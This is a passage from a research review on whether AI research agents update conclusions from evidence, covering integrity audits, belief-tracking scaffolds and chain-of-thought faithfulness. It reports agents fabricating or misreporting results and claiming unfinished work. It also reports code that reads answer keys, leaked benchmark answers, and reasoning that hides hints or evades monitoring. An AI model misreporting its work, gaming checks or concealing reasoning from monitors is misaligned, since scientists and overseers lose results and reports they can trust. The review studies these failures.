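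These agents kept a poor research design too long, but they dropped hypotheses too quickly, after small tests on artificial or hand-made data. Suppose an experiment has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.95, which lowers a belief of 50% only to about 42%. A researcher should then run a bigger experiment. *Agon* (2026), an account of another automated research system, describes agents that abandon an idea after one negative result, although a bug in the code is often the more likely explanation. The molecular biologists in the meetings Dunbar recorded instead suspected the method first and then reran the experiment.

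The agents did revise some beliefs well. The traits agent compared its method with a rival under the same training budget and withdrew its main claim when the results contradicted it. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented results to make its paper more attractive. The main agents delegated some work to subagents, which invented or misreported results five times. The main agents had been instructed to check that work and caught all five cases.

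Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The task also required a paper, so an agent that had found nothing couldn't just say so, which may have encouraged the sweeping negative conclusion. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the results. The scaffold might explain them, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. That agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days. It again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new, although it did find real data to test its method on.

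Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They report disagreeing about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or had become fixed on an idea. They cannot say how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as reliable.

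Other agents err by claiming too much. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts at the AI lab Lossfunk to produce machine-learning papers with six agents, each responsible for a stage of the work. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper that passed human and AI review at Agents4Science 2025, a venue that required an AI system as first author. One recurring fault was "overexcitement", in which the agents declared success despite obvious failures. According to the lab's post of the same name, the agents used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, so the base models were probably weaker than those in the two-question study. Four attempts are too few to show how common the fault is, but a much larger study found many papers with similar claims.

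### Defects in 135 follow-up papers

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and wrote down what a good follow-up would have to achieve. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Nine agents each attempted all 15. They received the original paper, its code and data, and the scientist's criteria, and had to submit a paper, code and logs, with no time limit.

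None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed a separate integrity check. For each problem, the check used a list of questions about faults that would make a paper untrustworthy whatever it reported, such as a number that can't be traced to the logs. An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, inspected the paper, code and logs and answered every question four times. A paper passed the check only if at least three of the four answers to each question were favourable. *Beyond fabrication*, a later study of the same papers, adds that the judge had to justify each answer and point to the evidence.

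| Defect | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| The paper and the code don't match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| A comparison or conclusion is misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports results for a baseline method | 15 |
| The code contains fixed values that the paper presents as computed | 2 |

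Many papers had several of these defects. Lee and colleagues describe the 114 as not honest, but an agent can produce most of these defects through carelessness. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included only one of the settings. The agent then wrote a second program to check that everything had run, and this program took its list of experiments from the first. It reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent relied on that report in its later reviews.

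The agents differed a great deal:

| Agent | Passed the integrity check (of 15) | Passed at least 90% of the questions (of 15) | Numbers contradicted evidence | Claimed uncompleted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 11 |
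| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

One bad answer was enough to fail a paper, much as one unused result was enough to put a trace in the 68% that Ríos-García and colleagues reported. The strict rule matters less here, because 104 papers, including every paper from the bottom six agents, would still fail if passing 90% of the questions were enough. Differences between related models suggest that the problem is shrinking. Opus 5.5 gave numbers that contradicted its evidence in 5 papers, compared with 14 for Opus 5.

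The count of 114 depends on the judge, which was also the base model of the best agent and graded that agent's papers. On a sample of 52 papers, its four verdicts on integrity all agreed 86.5% of the time. To check the grading, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to read three papers each, without telling them which agent had written which. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had met its scientific goal, but no paper met all of its scientist's conditions, so a judge that always answered no would also have agreed. The judge agreed with 83% of the major weaknesses that the scientists would have raised as reviewers, counting only those that its questions covered.

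Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the traces themselves. In 58, the agent accepted a limited check as proof that the work was complete, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement, but only noted this or carried on with a worse solution when it should have tried to fix the problem. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its new method did worse than the existing one on all three materials used to test whether it transferred. It had already made substantial attempts to improve the method, so it wrote the paper and reported the shortfall. The paper would not mislead a reader, but the scientist who proposed the problem wanted a method that worked.

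More time would probably not have helped the agents. DeepSeek's agent typically worked for 19.5 hours and GPT-5.6 Sol's for 2.9 hours, yet Sol's papers were much better. No agent tended to do better on the problems it spent more time on.

### A community that rewarded corrections

Agents behaved differently in the community that Maier describes, where other agents read their work and could check it. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv led the study. It began with one laboratory and grew to five, then 35. The 936 agents in those 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Human operators chose the topics and budgets and set up the hardware, but they were not supposed to write code, debug or edit papers.

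The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. If a study reported an accuracy of 71%, another agent could open the file and recompute it. Agents that audited headline findings in this way reproduced every claim they tested.

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims, making 32 corrections in all. The community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, and agents then cited both equally often. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. An agent in this setting had less to lose by withdrawing a claim than one whose task was to produce a publishable paper.

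The corrections are encouraging, but we don't know how many were needed. The other 42 agents may have had nothing to correct or may have missed their mistakes. Many of the 32 corrections came within hours of the announcement, which could also mean that the agents announced results too early.

### What reviewers caught by running the code

In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with an agent as editor. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about four cents each. The referees, also language models, read only the text of a paper. In a test on 16 flawed drafts, they caught the flaw in 11. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions described the limitation. If half the drafts a journal receives are flawed, an objection from these referees raises the chance that a draft is flawed only from 50% to 52%.

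The referees paused when their credits ran out, so the editor read the code of three waiting papers itself. Within 15 minutes it found that none of the programs did what its paper claimed. One was supposed to verify answers but looked them up in the answer key. Another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. The third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

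These faults also show a limit of the ledger. A number computed using answers the program should not have had will still match its output file, so an agent that recomputes the number from the file will confirm it. To find the fault, someone has to read the program that produced the file.

A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the data supplied with the papers. These tests overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The criticisms were therefore useful as suggestions for what to test, but the referees' verdicts were little help in identifying which papers were sound.

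*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) reports even better results for auditors that have the code and a record of where each result came from. The system's developers took 50 claims from a finished project and inflated 25 of them. An auditor built on GPT-5.6 Sol identified the inflated claims with an F1 score of 0.965, where 1 means catching all of them with no false alarms. However, inflated claims are fairly easy to detect because they contradict the project's own record. The developers were also testing their own system.

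Running a paper's code can confirm its numbers without showing whether the paper interprets them correctly. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result in the 936-agent study, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. Human authors often make this mistake too, and it resembles the TabPFN agent's inference that all possible signals would fail because a few had. Some agents also mistook technical faults for findings. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. Checking such a graph against its data files could miss the mistake, since the numbers could all match.

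Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research, but the evidence is weaker than that finding suggests. Two Gemini models, reading only the text, compared 202 agent papers with matched human preprints and rated the agents' papers about two points higher out of ten for experimental rigour and for keeping claims in line with the evidence. The study also tested 21 text-only judges on papers with scrambled words, and all of them failed. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

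The finding on novelty is similar to that of Kirgis and colleagues. Among papers on continual learning (teaching a model new things without it forgetting old ones), 76% of human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of agent studies. The agents usually diagnosed a problem and stopped there. The human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favour new methods, so the gap between agents and ordinary researchers is probably smaller.

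### When agents corrected themselves

In these studies, agents corrected themselves most readily when a quick check could settle the matter and they only had to change or withdraw a claim. The leaked benchmark answers and the subagents' false reports were both such cases. Agents did much worse when fixing the problem required a better experiment or a new idea, even if reviewers had told them what was wrong.

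*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a project where a formal checker could verify some of the agents' work. The agents caught one another presenting single measurements as general laws and retracted those claims. A literature search on the last morning showed that two results they had believed new had predecessors. The paper credits the checking process more than the models' ability, but it is a case study of one project, written by the people behind it, with no comparison group.

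Telling agents to keep to the evidence was not enough. The instructions in *Into the Unknown* required every number to trace to the logs, but 85 papers still contained numbers that contradicted the record. The 936-agent community had a ledger, readers who used it, and credit for negative results. Any of these might explain the corrections, as might the first laboratory's replication process.

The results for Claude Opus 4.8 show how hard it is to compare the studies. Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresentation in its two papers, while all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity check. The studies used different scaffolds and tasks, and they also defined faults differently. Kirgis and colleagues looked for results that the agent had hidden or distorted to support a better story. Lee and colleagues counted any mismatch between a paper and its code, whatever the reason.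 Nguyen noticed that the main text and an appendix of the TabPFN paper described its alarm in incompatible ways. At least one description must have been wrong, so that paper might well have failed Lee and colleagues' stricter check too.

The studies also differed in subject matter. The 936-agent community's experiments on small language models took less compute to rerun than a plasma simulation, and none of the studies involved a physical laboratory. To find out what makes agents correct themselves, someone would have to give the same agents the same problems and change one condition at a time, for instance by removing the ledger or the credit for negative results.

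## Why evidence fails to move the conclusion, and what has been tried

In most of these cases, the agent already had the result that should have changed its conclusion, or could easily have got it. Researchers have proposed at least five explanations for why the conclusion stayed the same, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Proposed cause | What should happen if it is right | Evidence so far |
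|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge outweighs the data | Agents follow the data once they can't recognise the subject | Experimental, and strong for questions about genes |
| Training rewards only the final answer | Written reasoning has little effect on the answer, and more if training rewards the reasoning too | Experimental, but in small models solving puzzles |
| Training for helpfulness favours a confident positive report | Models propose and report fewer null results after this training | Mixed, mostly conjecture |
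| Results get lost in long histories | A separate record of results reduces the failures | Experimental, but open to another reading |
| The answer format forces a choice | Agents stop giving unsupported answers once they may decline | Experimental, mainly for missing evidence |

None of these explanations covers every case. Prior knowledge explains much of the single-cell failures, since agents followed reversed data far more often when Zhang and Li hid the gene names. It can't explain the errors in DERELAB, which used made-up words. Long histories can't explain the single-cell failures, because those runs were short. Letting agents decline to answer helped much less with reversed evidence than with missing evidence.

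Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested the second cause. They trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only correct final answers. To see whether a model used its written reasoning, they cut the reasoning off after each token (a word or part of one) and measured how likely the model then was to give the same answer. If $p_k$ is that probability after $k$ of the $T$ tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

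$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k\,\|\,p_T)$$

where JS measures how far apart two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal.

In the main experiment, this score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks. On 18 it ended below 0.1, which means the model had more or less settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. Models trained to answer such puzzles directly did about as well, so the reasoning may have been unnecessary. When Yu and colleagues also rewarded reasoning that affected the answer and was clear enough for another model to follow, both qualities improved with no loss of accuracy. The models had at most 7 billion parameters and ran no experiments, so it is still a conjecture that the same training makes scientific agents ignore their data.

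Developers train models for science this way. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training recipe that scores answers on several criteria and gives by far the most weight to whether the final answer is correct.

The evidence on helpfulness is weaker. Bao and colleagues found that training to follow instructions had mixed effects on how often models propose null hypotheses. The 936-agent community seldom reported support for its main hypotheses, so if this training does push agents towards positive reports, other conditions can outweigh it.

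### The argument that agents are not built for discovery

Bisht and colleagues think the problem starts before any scaffold is added. They accept that agents are useful collaborators, but they give four reasons why current agents can't manage autonomous discovery, by which they mean the whole research cycle, including choosing the problem and interpreting the results.

People still choose which problems to study, and AI draws them towards those with plenty of data. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5%. Language models also learn from published work, which leaves out failed experiments and much of a laboratory's practical knowledge. An agent looking for a battery material may therefore recommend one that several groups have abandoned without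 publishing their results.

Their third reason is that training on human preferences narrows the range of ideas. They asked 12 models from four providers to propose hypotheses extending 102 papers. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas by their measure, and ten hypotheses from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. Finally, they argue that most benchmarks reward single predictions, and that agents have no way to feed the results of physical experiments back into the models that produce their predictions.

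Bisht and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor better scaffolds will be enough. A critic agent, for example, can only choose among ideas the base model has already produced. They also cite the finding that the scaffold explained 1.5% of the variance in success, but this isn't independent support, because Jablonka and Krishnan worked on both papers.

The best reply starts from their own recommendation that agents keep a persistent record of beliefs that new results can change. A scaffold can supply at least a simple one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that machines, unlike people, can track probabilities over very many hypotheses and repeat simulations without tiring. Some systems also learn from physical results, as the one in the Chalmers yeast laboratory did. Agents with similar ideas can still catch each other's mistakes by running the code, as the 936-agent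 community did.

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) goes further and suggests that sophisticated scientific reasoning may emerge from systems grounded mainly in language. This suggestion is conditional on sustained success, so it is more a prediction than a rebuttal.

The reply doesn't solve the problems of choosing what to study and of results missing from the literature. For example, no scaffold can retrieve a failed synthesis that nobody recorded. But Bisht and colleagues' claim that scaffolding can't correct the failure to revise beliefs is weaker, because several scaffolds have since reduced that failure.

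### Keeping a record of beliefs

In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built a fairly simple registry where the agent enters each hypothesis with a probability. The agent can change that probability only by attaching evidence. If the evidence is a computation or an analysis, the agent must first certify it as sound. The software lets the agent declare a hypothesis supported when its probability is 0.8 or above and refuted when it is 0.2 or below.

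In three runs on a materials question, an agent with the registry regularly updated its beliefs, while one with an ordinary planning scaffold never explicitly did. This is partly because only the registry included prompts to update. The comparison also doesn't show that the registry made the conclusions more accurate. Across three tasks, the agent never overturned a hypothesis with a starting value above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that those hypotheses may have deserved their high starting values, or that the agent may not have tested them hard enough.

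The agent also certifies its own evidence, so a well-organized registry can still be wrong. *DiscoveryAgent* assigns the checking to separate audit agents. Scientists who worked with these agents found 14 times as many real errors as scientists who reviewed the records by hand.

EpiCompass, the scaffold introduced in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, stores a tree of hypotheses. For every hypothesis and every experiment, it records whether the result supports the hypothesis, conflicts with it or has no bearing on it. It works as follows:

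1. When the agent is ready to propose a hypothesis, the base model writes four and picks one, weighing how well each fits the evidence and whether it opens a new direction.
2. After each experiment or new hypothesis, the scaffold compares the hypotheses with all the results so far, and the base model divides its belief among them again.
3. The agent regularly sees a summary of the leading hypotheses and the conflicts that remain.
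4. When the agent first submits an answer, the scaffold shows it the whole tree, and the agent can revise the answer, run more experiments or confirm it.

The table compares EpiCompass with plain ReAct and with Popper, a method for trying to falsify the agent's hypothesis before submission. The first three rows show how often agents recovered the altered laws of NewtonBench, and the other rows show how often they found the rate law of an enzyme reaction.

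| Task and base model | ReAct | Popper | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 53.7% | 60.9% |
| Physics, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 44.2% | 53.0% |
| Physics, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 66.5% | 72.1% |
| Enzymes, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.2% | 75.3% | 79.0% |
| Enzymes, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.7% | 70.4% | 90.1% |
| Enzymes, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 69.1% | 67.9% | 85.2% |

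With Flash-Lite on the physics task, the share of runs in which the agent recognised a conflict but kept its belief fell from 15.7% to 9.5%. The share in which the agent made claims its own data didn't support fell less, from 25.1% to 19.8%.

The belief updates accounted for only part of the improvement. Removing them lowered Flash-Lite's physics score from 60.9% to 57.7%. Removing the final check as well lowered it to 54.6%, and then going back to one candidate hypothesis at a time lowered it to 47.8%. About half of the gain therefore came from considering several hypotheses, as Platt would have advised. On the enzyme task, the belief updates mattered most.

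Better predictions didn't always come with better explanations. On a third benchmark, where agents studied moving particles in invented worlds, EpiCompass cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's prediction error to a tenth, but the model's explanation score fell from 0.54 to 0.51.

### Rules that later observations can overturn

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, store what an agent learns about its surroundings as rules of the form

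$$C\wedge A\Rightarrow Y$$

meaning that if condition $C$ holds and the agent does $A$, then $Y$ follows. In their illustration, an agent expects a compound to be stable up to 120 °C, but it decomposes at 100 °C. The agent suspects the temperature, but the cause could also be the heating time or the vessel, so it keeps all three hypotheses until further tests separate them.

The event that suggested a rule can't by itself justify relying on it. The agent may act on the rule only after enough supporting results from different episodes, objects and tests. When it finds a counterexample, the agent first narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If too little support is left, the agent stops relying on the rule but keeps a record of it, so later evidence can restore the rule. The agent retires a rule that has met repeated counterexamples and has no support left.

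One test had a locked door and three keys, and the key that worked changed without notice after 20 of 40 episodes. EvoBelief's success rate rose from 62% before the change to 95% after it in one version of the task, and from 78% to 82% in the other. The same system without learned rules solved one episode in 240. Wang and colleagues had used those random seeds during development, but on new seeds EvoBelief still solved 70% of episodes, compared with 1% without the rules. It also did well when they shuffled the names of the colours and rooms, so it was probably relying on what it observed.

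In a simulated laboratory, the agent had to work out how a property of crystals determined a reactor's resonance. EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 ordinary versions and 7 of 12 harder ones, while three other methods completed none. On a plant-growing task, its lead over the best alternative was within the margin of error. Counting confirmations suits environments where the same action reliably has the same effect, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that noisier ones would need statistical tests.

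### Surprise relative to earlier findings

*AutoDiscovery* (2025) uses changes in a language model's beliefs to decide what to investigate. The model estimates how likely a hypothesis is, before and after the system tests it on a dataset. The system rewards its search for large changes between the two estimates, called Bayesian surprise. The first estimate doesn't take earlier findings into account, so the search can be rewarded many times for nearly the same finding.

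Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, store each hypothesis with its result and show the model the 25 most similar ones before it gives the first estimate. If $\theta$ is the degree of support for the hypothesis, a finding counts as surprising when

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\theta\mid\text{new result}]-\mathbb{E}[\theta\mid\text{earlier findings}]\,\big|\geq 0.3$$

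Suppose the model would give a hypothesis a probability of 0.4 without any findings and 0.9 after the test. The old method counts that change as a surprise. But if earlier findings had already raised the estimate to 0.8, the test raised it by only 0.1, which is no longer a surprise.

The updated estimates reduced the number of surprises by a net 37.5%. They removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number. Specialists in neuroscience and social science also judged that earlier findings would have helped to anticipate 21 of 76 supposed surprises.

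Using the new measure as the reward made almost no difference to what the search found, so Agarwal and colleagues changed how the search picks hypotheses. It now skips a hypothesis if earlier findings have already shifted the model's belief about it, avoids near-duplicates and favours hypotheses unlike the previous ones. This produced 31% more surprises by the new measure, and removing duplicates accounted for about half of that gain. A surprising finding may still be false, and if an early result is wrong, the new search is less likely to test the same idea again. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method can suppress hypotheses worth revisiting.

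### Rival explanations and stored results

Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *StatefulDiscovery*, gave agents 40 datasets but no questions to answer, and let them run up to 40 analyses on each. Their scaffold stores patterns in the data, investigations, hypotheses, planned analyses, results, the status of each investigation and what is left to explore. For each investigation, the agent lists a main hypothesis, its rivals and ways the pattern could be an artefact. After the analyses, it marks each of these as supported, weakened, refuted or undecided.

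In one example, the agent found that reading faster reduced accuracy more for dyslexic readers than for other readers. A check that resampled the data was inconclusive, so the agent kept its claim cautious.

An LLM judge scored the claims from 1 to 5 for evidence and for scientific value. StatefulDiscovery produced 64 claims that scored at least 4 on both, compared with 52 for the best competing system and 47 for an agent without the scaffold. However, its claims averaged 3.76 for evidence, while those of the agent without the scaffold averaged 4.22. StatefulDiscovery's claims were more ambitious and therefore harder to support.

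Chen and colleagues also removed the stored records but left the agent's assessments in the conversation history. The number of high-quality claims dropped from 64 to 24, and the average evidence score fell to 3.11. This suggests that agents lose track of results in a long history, although having to fill in a structured record may itself help. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues found that the model anticipated results better when given 25 relevant findings than when given the full list.

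### Trying to break the claim first

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, want agents to look first for ways a claim can fail. A programming agent can run its code to see whether it works, but an agent that reanalyses a fixed dataset gets no new measurements, so it can keep producing plausible stories.

In one demonstration, two agents analysed the same American health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded using defensible methods. The first reported that the symptom score was 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood serum, and the second an effect close to zero.

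The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's 95% interval, on the same scale, ran from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to count against the link. The demonstration shows how easily an agent can deliver the report it was asked for. It doesn't show what the agent would do without the instruction, so it is weak evidence that training for helpfulness is to blame.

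Fa and Culjak propose that every claim should come with the best attempt to refute it. Journals would ask for an analysis that others can run, and reviewers would use agents to try to break the main claim. Scientists have often skipped such checks because they take time, but running them with an agent takes almost no effort. Fa and Culjak would treat an agent's conclusion as a hypothesis until an experiment has confirmed it.

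They cite Popper as evidence that agents can already do this. In the comparison with EpiCompass, adding Popper's tests improved results in three of six cases, made no difference in one and lowered them in two, once from 87.7% to 70.4%. A failed test indicates that something is wrong with the hypothesis, but the agent still has to think of a better one, and the test itself may be faulty. Asking models to test opposite cases helped in the number games, where the feedback was always correct.

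### Whether scaffolds matter after all

These gains don't contradict the results of Ríos-García and colleagues, because neither of their two scaffolds keeps a record of beliefs. They also describe replaying earlier runs as an extreme form of scaffolding. Replaying gives the agent more history to read but doesn't make it compare each result with its hypothesis.

A rough calculation from the six physics scores for ReAct and EpiCompass attributes about 72% of the variation to the base model and about 25% to the scaffold. These shares aren't directly comparable with the 1.5%, because they ignore differences between tasks, but they show that a scaffold can matter a good deal. The base model still matters more. Flash-Lite scored 60.9% with EpiCompass, while Muse-Glimmer scored 66.5% with plain ReAct.

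How well a scaffold works also depends on the model using it. With Takahara and Mizoguchi's registry, GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and settled all of them, while GPT-4.1 proposed 4. In one run, GPT-4.1 ran computations but never attached the results to any hypothesis, so evidence went unused even though the scaffold was designed to connect it with beliefs.

Some of what a scaffold stores can be reused with a different base model. In *EvoSCM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) represent beliefs as competing causal models and use experiments to revise them. They found that the revised causal models also worked with other base models.

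### Training on the reasoning itself

Ríos-García and colleagues want developers to make reasoning itself a training target. *SCI-PRM* (2026) describes one way to do this, with a model that scores each step of a scientific solution, taking into account the tool calls and their outputs so far. Developers can use the scores to pick the best of several attempts or as a reward in training.

*SciResearcher* (2026) reports that training made a small research agent use its tools more. The agent answered 19.5% of a set of hard biology and chemistry questions, up over 11 percentage points. The paper interprets the extra tool use as less reliance on memory, but an agent can call a tool and ignore what it returns.

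Rewarding the steps may teach a model to write reasoning that scores well while it still settles on its answer in advance. The reward for causal importance that Yu and colleagues used guards against this because it depends on whether the reasoning changes the answer, but it doesn't measure whether the reasoning agrees with the data. Ríos-García and colleagues suggest that their eight tasks could help train models to reason in agreement with the data, because the software can score the steps of a run as well as its result. They haven't yet trained a model this way.

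## What an evaluation needs to tell reasoning from evidence apart from its appearance

An evaluation of whether agents reason from data needs a score that rises when an agent uses its evidence but not when it only appears to. Psychologists call this construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the ability it targets. The paper reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% came with some evidence of validity. Only 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

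One way to check a score is to compare it with other scores. Two tests of the same ability should broadly agree (convergent validity), and neither should mainly measure some other ability (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces both ideas to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. Accuracy on the single-cell questions has poor discriminant validity because the Claude agents could answer most of them without the data, so the score mostly measures what they already know. Convergent validity is hard to check at present because the 2026 studies mostly tested different agents on different tasks.

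### What each method can show

| Method | What the evaluator varies | What a pass shows | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome scoring | Nothing | The answer matches the key | Whether the agent used the data | One run and an automatic check |
| Process scoring | Nothing | The written steps look sound | Whether those steps produced the answer | A person or an LLM judge to read each trace |
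| Runs without data | Whether the agent gets the data | A low score shows that memory and guessing aren't enough | Whether any one answer came from the data | A few extra runs per question |
| Edited data | The evidence for the answer | The answer follows these edits | How the agent responds to other edits | Edits built and checked by hand, and several runs |
| Altered laws | The law behind a simulation | The agent found a law it could not have memorised | Whether it would do so with real measurements | A simulator, and a check that the data separate the laws |
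| Changed conditions | A setting such as distance or temperature | The explanation predicts a new case | Whether a rival explanation predicts it too | A precise prediction and perhaps one more experiment |
| Calculated posteriors | The strength of the evidence in the prompt | The model's probabilities match Bayes' rule | Whether it can find and weigh evidence by itself | Little, once someone has written the probability model |
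| Expert review | Nothing | The work persuades a specialist | What the agent would have concluded from other data | Hours of a specialist's time |

Zhang and Li prove that one run can't show whether an answer depended on the data. This limit applies to outcome scoring, process scoring and expert review, however good the reader is. Expert review is still the only method in the table that can judge whether an experiment was worth running. Runs without data test the questions more than the agent, because an agent that could have answered from memory may still have analysed the file properly.

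### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

A model's written reasoning may not reliably record what produced its answer, which limits what an evaluation can learn from reading the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known experiments that suggest this. In one, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt's examples so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

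In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues put a suggested answer, such as "the answer is C", into the prompt. Models usually chose that answer, and would often have chosen a different one without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be accurate in what it does state. They sampled many responses to each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time, though two others stayed below 50%. When the hint was in metadata or in marks beside the options, extra attempts hardly increased how often models mentioned it. Their distinction between incomplete and false reasoning is fair, but an auditor usually has only one trace, and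 an omission can mislead the auditor even if the stated reasoning is accurate.

Newer models have the same problem. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. A person's preference, such as a liberal or conservative outlook, appeared in either the user's message or the output of a tool. When it came from a tool, all 15 models were less likely to write that they were tailoring their answer to it, and the share of runs that followed the preference without stating this was 3 to 21 percentage points higher. The result is worrying for scientific agents, which get nearly all their evidence through tools, although a political outlook is very different from a measurement. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed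 the gap for seven of them and widened it for four.

Outside auditors may find the reasoning of the leading commercial models even less useful. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading that reasoning. The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra hides anything in ordinary scientific work.

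How much the written steps matter also depends on the difficulty of the question. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions by a small model, changed a number or an operation in one step, and made the model continue from there. The final answer was wrong in only 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, but 64.5% on harder, multi-step arithmetic. They tested only small, older models. If agents behave the same way, their reasoning will be least informative on questions that are easy for them, including those they can answer from memory.

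A reader also can't easily tell from the wording which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small models 50 times from each step of their reasoning and counted how often the models reached the same final answer. In one solution to a geometry problem, two steps began "Alternatively, maybe" and raised the possibility of an error. One left the probability of the final answer unchanged, while the other uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. LLM judges were poor at picking out the important steps. A model trained to do so did fairly well on solutions that ended in a wrong answer but badly on those that ended in a right one, which are the cases where an auditor most needs help.

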